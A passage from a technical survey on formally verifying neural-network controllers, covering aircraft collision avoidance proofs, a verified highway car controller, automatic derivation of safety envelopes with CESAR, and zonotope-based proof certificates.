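A "safe" verdict means that the network for that previous advisory always outputs a permitted advisory. The induction works only if every network is safe, because each new advisory determines which network is used next. An encounter that begins under "do not climb" can switch to one of the six unsafe networks a second later. The two safety proofs also assume that the intruder flies level. A partial search found counterexamples for both networks when the intruder climbs or descends.

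### Why VerticalCAS also has a safety proof

Julian and Kochenderfer had proved VerticalCAS safe with their cell tables, also for intruders in level flight. The two results do not contradict each other, because they concern different networks and different assumptions:

| | Julian and Kochenderfer | Teuber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Nine, 103 kilobytes in all | Six layers of 45 units each |
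| Acceleration after an ordinary climb or descend advisory | 12.2 ft/s², with a tolerance of up to 5 | At least 8.0 ft/s² |
| Acceleration after a strengthened advisory | 13.4 ft/s², with a tolerance of up to 5 | At least 10.7 ft/s² |
| Start states | 40 seconds ahead, or arriving later from above or below | Any state in the invariant, 6 to 40 seconds ahead |
| "Clear of conflict" | Included | Left out |

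The file size shows that these networks differ from those in the cell-table proof. A network with four inputs, six layers of 45 units and nine outputs has 10,989 weights and constants. At four bytes per value, nine such networks take up about 396 kilobytes, almost four times as much as those in the cell-table proof.

Slow pilots cannot be the whole explanation, because at a tolerance of 5 the cell-table proof allows accelerations down to 7.2 and 8.4 feet per second squared, which are below the envelope's minimum. But the envelope gives the pilot more freedom to climb faster. After an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, any faster climb also counts as compliance.

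The difference in start states probably matters more. The cell tables follow encounters from 40 seconds ahead, so they include only situations that the networks' earlier advisories can lead to. The envelope check covers every state in the invariant with every previous advisory. A network can therefore fail the check for a bad reversal six seconds before a collision, even if its earlier advisories would have prevented that situation. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require running both methods on the same networks.

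The stricter check helps when something unexpected happens, such as a pilot ignoring an advisory or the system switching on late. The aircraft may then be in a state that no normal encounter reaches, but a network that passed the envelope check still acts safely there as long as the invariant holds. A designer who knows that some states are unreachable can prove a smaller invariant and repeat the query, but this requires a new proof about the plant.

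### Highway driving

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), members of the same group, applied VerSAILLE to a car on a highway lane in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. The other car can change its speed at any time, and the controlled car's reaction time and braking force can vary within limits. The invariant requires the cars' stopping positions to be at least a car's length apart, even if the car in front brakes as hard as possible and the car behind brakes only as hard as it is guaranteed to. For example, if both drive at 30 metres per second and brake at 8 and 5 metres per second squared, the one in front stops after 56 metres and the one behind after 90, so the gap between them must be at least 34 metres.

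The network that Prebet and colleagues trained in a public highway simulator failed the check. NCubeV returned 14,917 counterexample regions in 3.6 hours. They simulated one state from each region, which produced 538 crashes with the simulator's normal traffic and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop. In a separate test with emergency stops, the car it controlled crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs from states in the invariant. Cars in the simulator rarely brake hard, so the network had never learned to handle it.

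They then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 units, and let other cars make emergency stops during training. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but NCubeV found 11,059 counterexample regions, and simulations started in these regions led to thousands of crashes.

A network that fails verification can still drive if the monitor formula checks each action. When Prebet and colleagues replaced the first network's forbidden actions with braking, the crash rate in the emergency-stop test fell from 99.6 percent to zero, and the average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. Safety then depends on the monitor and a fallback action instead of on the network.

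The case also shows that a proof may not apply to the system in use. In the written specification, the network's "brake" output slows the car, but in the simulator's default setting it lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore speeds up to 15 m/s when the network "brakes". Prebet and colleagues had to change the setting before their proof applied. In simulations of the second network, up to 181 crashes happened even when the car braked fully, which the proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these crashes, and they disappeared with finer steps.

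### Computing envelopes automatically

All these checks depend on an envelope and an invariant that someone has already found and proved. For cruise control the derivation takes a few lines, but the aircraft envelope required a separate research project. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) automates part of this work. The user supplies the plant's equations, a finite list of actions and the safety condition, and CESAR derives the invariant and the condition under which each action is permitted.

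Their leading example is a train at position p with speed v that must not pass a point e. Every T seconds at most, it can choose to accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B. CESAR treats control as a game in which the controller picks the actions and an opponent picks how long each control step lasts. The largest possible invariant is the set of states from which the controller can always win. Because the game may go on forever, one cannot in general compute this set directly, so CESAR first restricts the controller to a single action that it repeats forever. For the train, braking forever gives

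e − p > v²/(2B).

Nothing is lost here, since a train that braking cannot save is beyond saving. An action is then permitted if one control step of it leads back into the invariant. Braking always qualifies, and accelerating does when

e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

With v = 20 metres per second, B = 1, A = 0.5 and T = 1, the train must be more than 200 metres from e and may accelerate only if it is more than 230 metres away.

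Some plants require the controller to change its action. In one benchmark, a robot that can only move left or down travels through an L-shaped corridor. From the upper part, it has to go left and then turn down at the corner. It cannot choose exactly when to turn, so this maneuver works only if the corridor is wider than the distance the robot covers in one control step. CESAR finds this condition by allowing the controller one switch before it settles on a final action, and the method can allow more switches if necessary.

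Kabra and colleagues tested CESAR on eight benchmarks, which took between 14 and 49 seconds each, and KeYmaera X confirmed all eight envelopes. For six of them, they also showed by hand that no larger invariant exists. CESAR had to approximate for the other two because their differential equations have no usable closed solution. The main obstacle to larger problems is quantifier elimination, the algebraic step that turns the game into a plain formula, because its worst-case running time is doubly exponential.

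Numerical tools can handle more state variables but round their results. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) combines a numerical tool with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The numerical tool computes the envelope as a zonotope of pairs (x, u), where u is a permitted input in state x. KeYmaera X then has to confirm that holding u for one control step keeps the plant within its limits and ends in a state that also has a permitted input.

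Both conditions come down to whether one zonotope lies inside another. A zonotope with centre c and generator matrix G lies inside one with centre b and matrix H if there are a matrix Γ and a vector β with

HΓ = G, Hβ = b − c,

and if the absolute values in each row of Γ and β together add up to at most 1. Every point c + Gλ then equals b + H(Γλ − β), with all entries of Γλ − β between −1 and 1. Finding Γ and β takes a linear program, while checking them takes only multiplication. Hellwig and colleagues also prove a version with a small margin, so that a fast solver with rounding errors can supply the numbers.

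They demonstrate the method on an object pushed along a line and on a jet engine, each with two state variables. In both cases they checked the containment only by looking at a plot, so neither example is a finished machine-checked proof. For the pushed object, the printed error bounds on the motion are about a millionth, too small to cover the disturbances of up to 0.1 that the plant model allows.

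*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) deals with plants whose model contains a trained network. For each box of states, the method bounds the plant function above and below by functions that are linear in the control input, using the same kind of linear network bounds as CROWN. The method computes an invariant set for this plant, including its network, and the controller can still be chosen.
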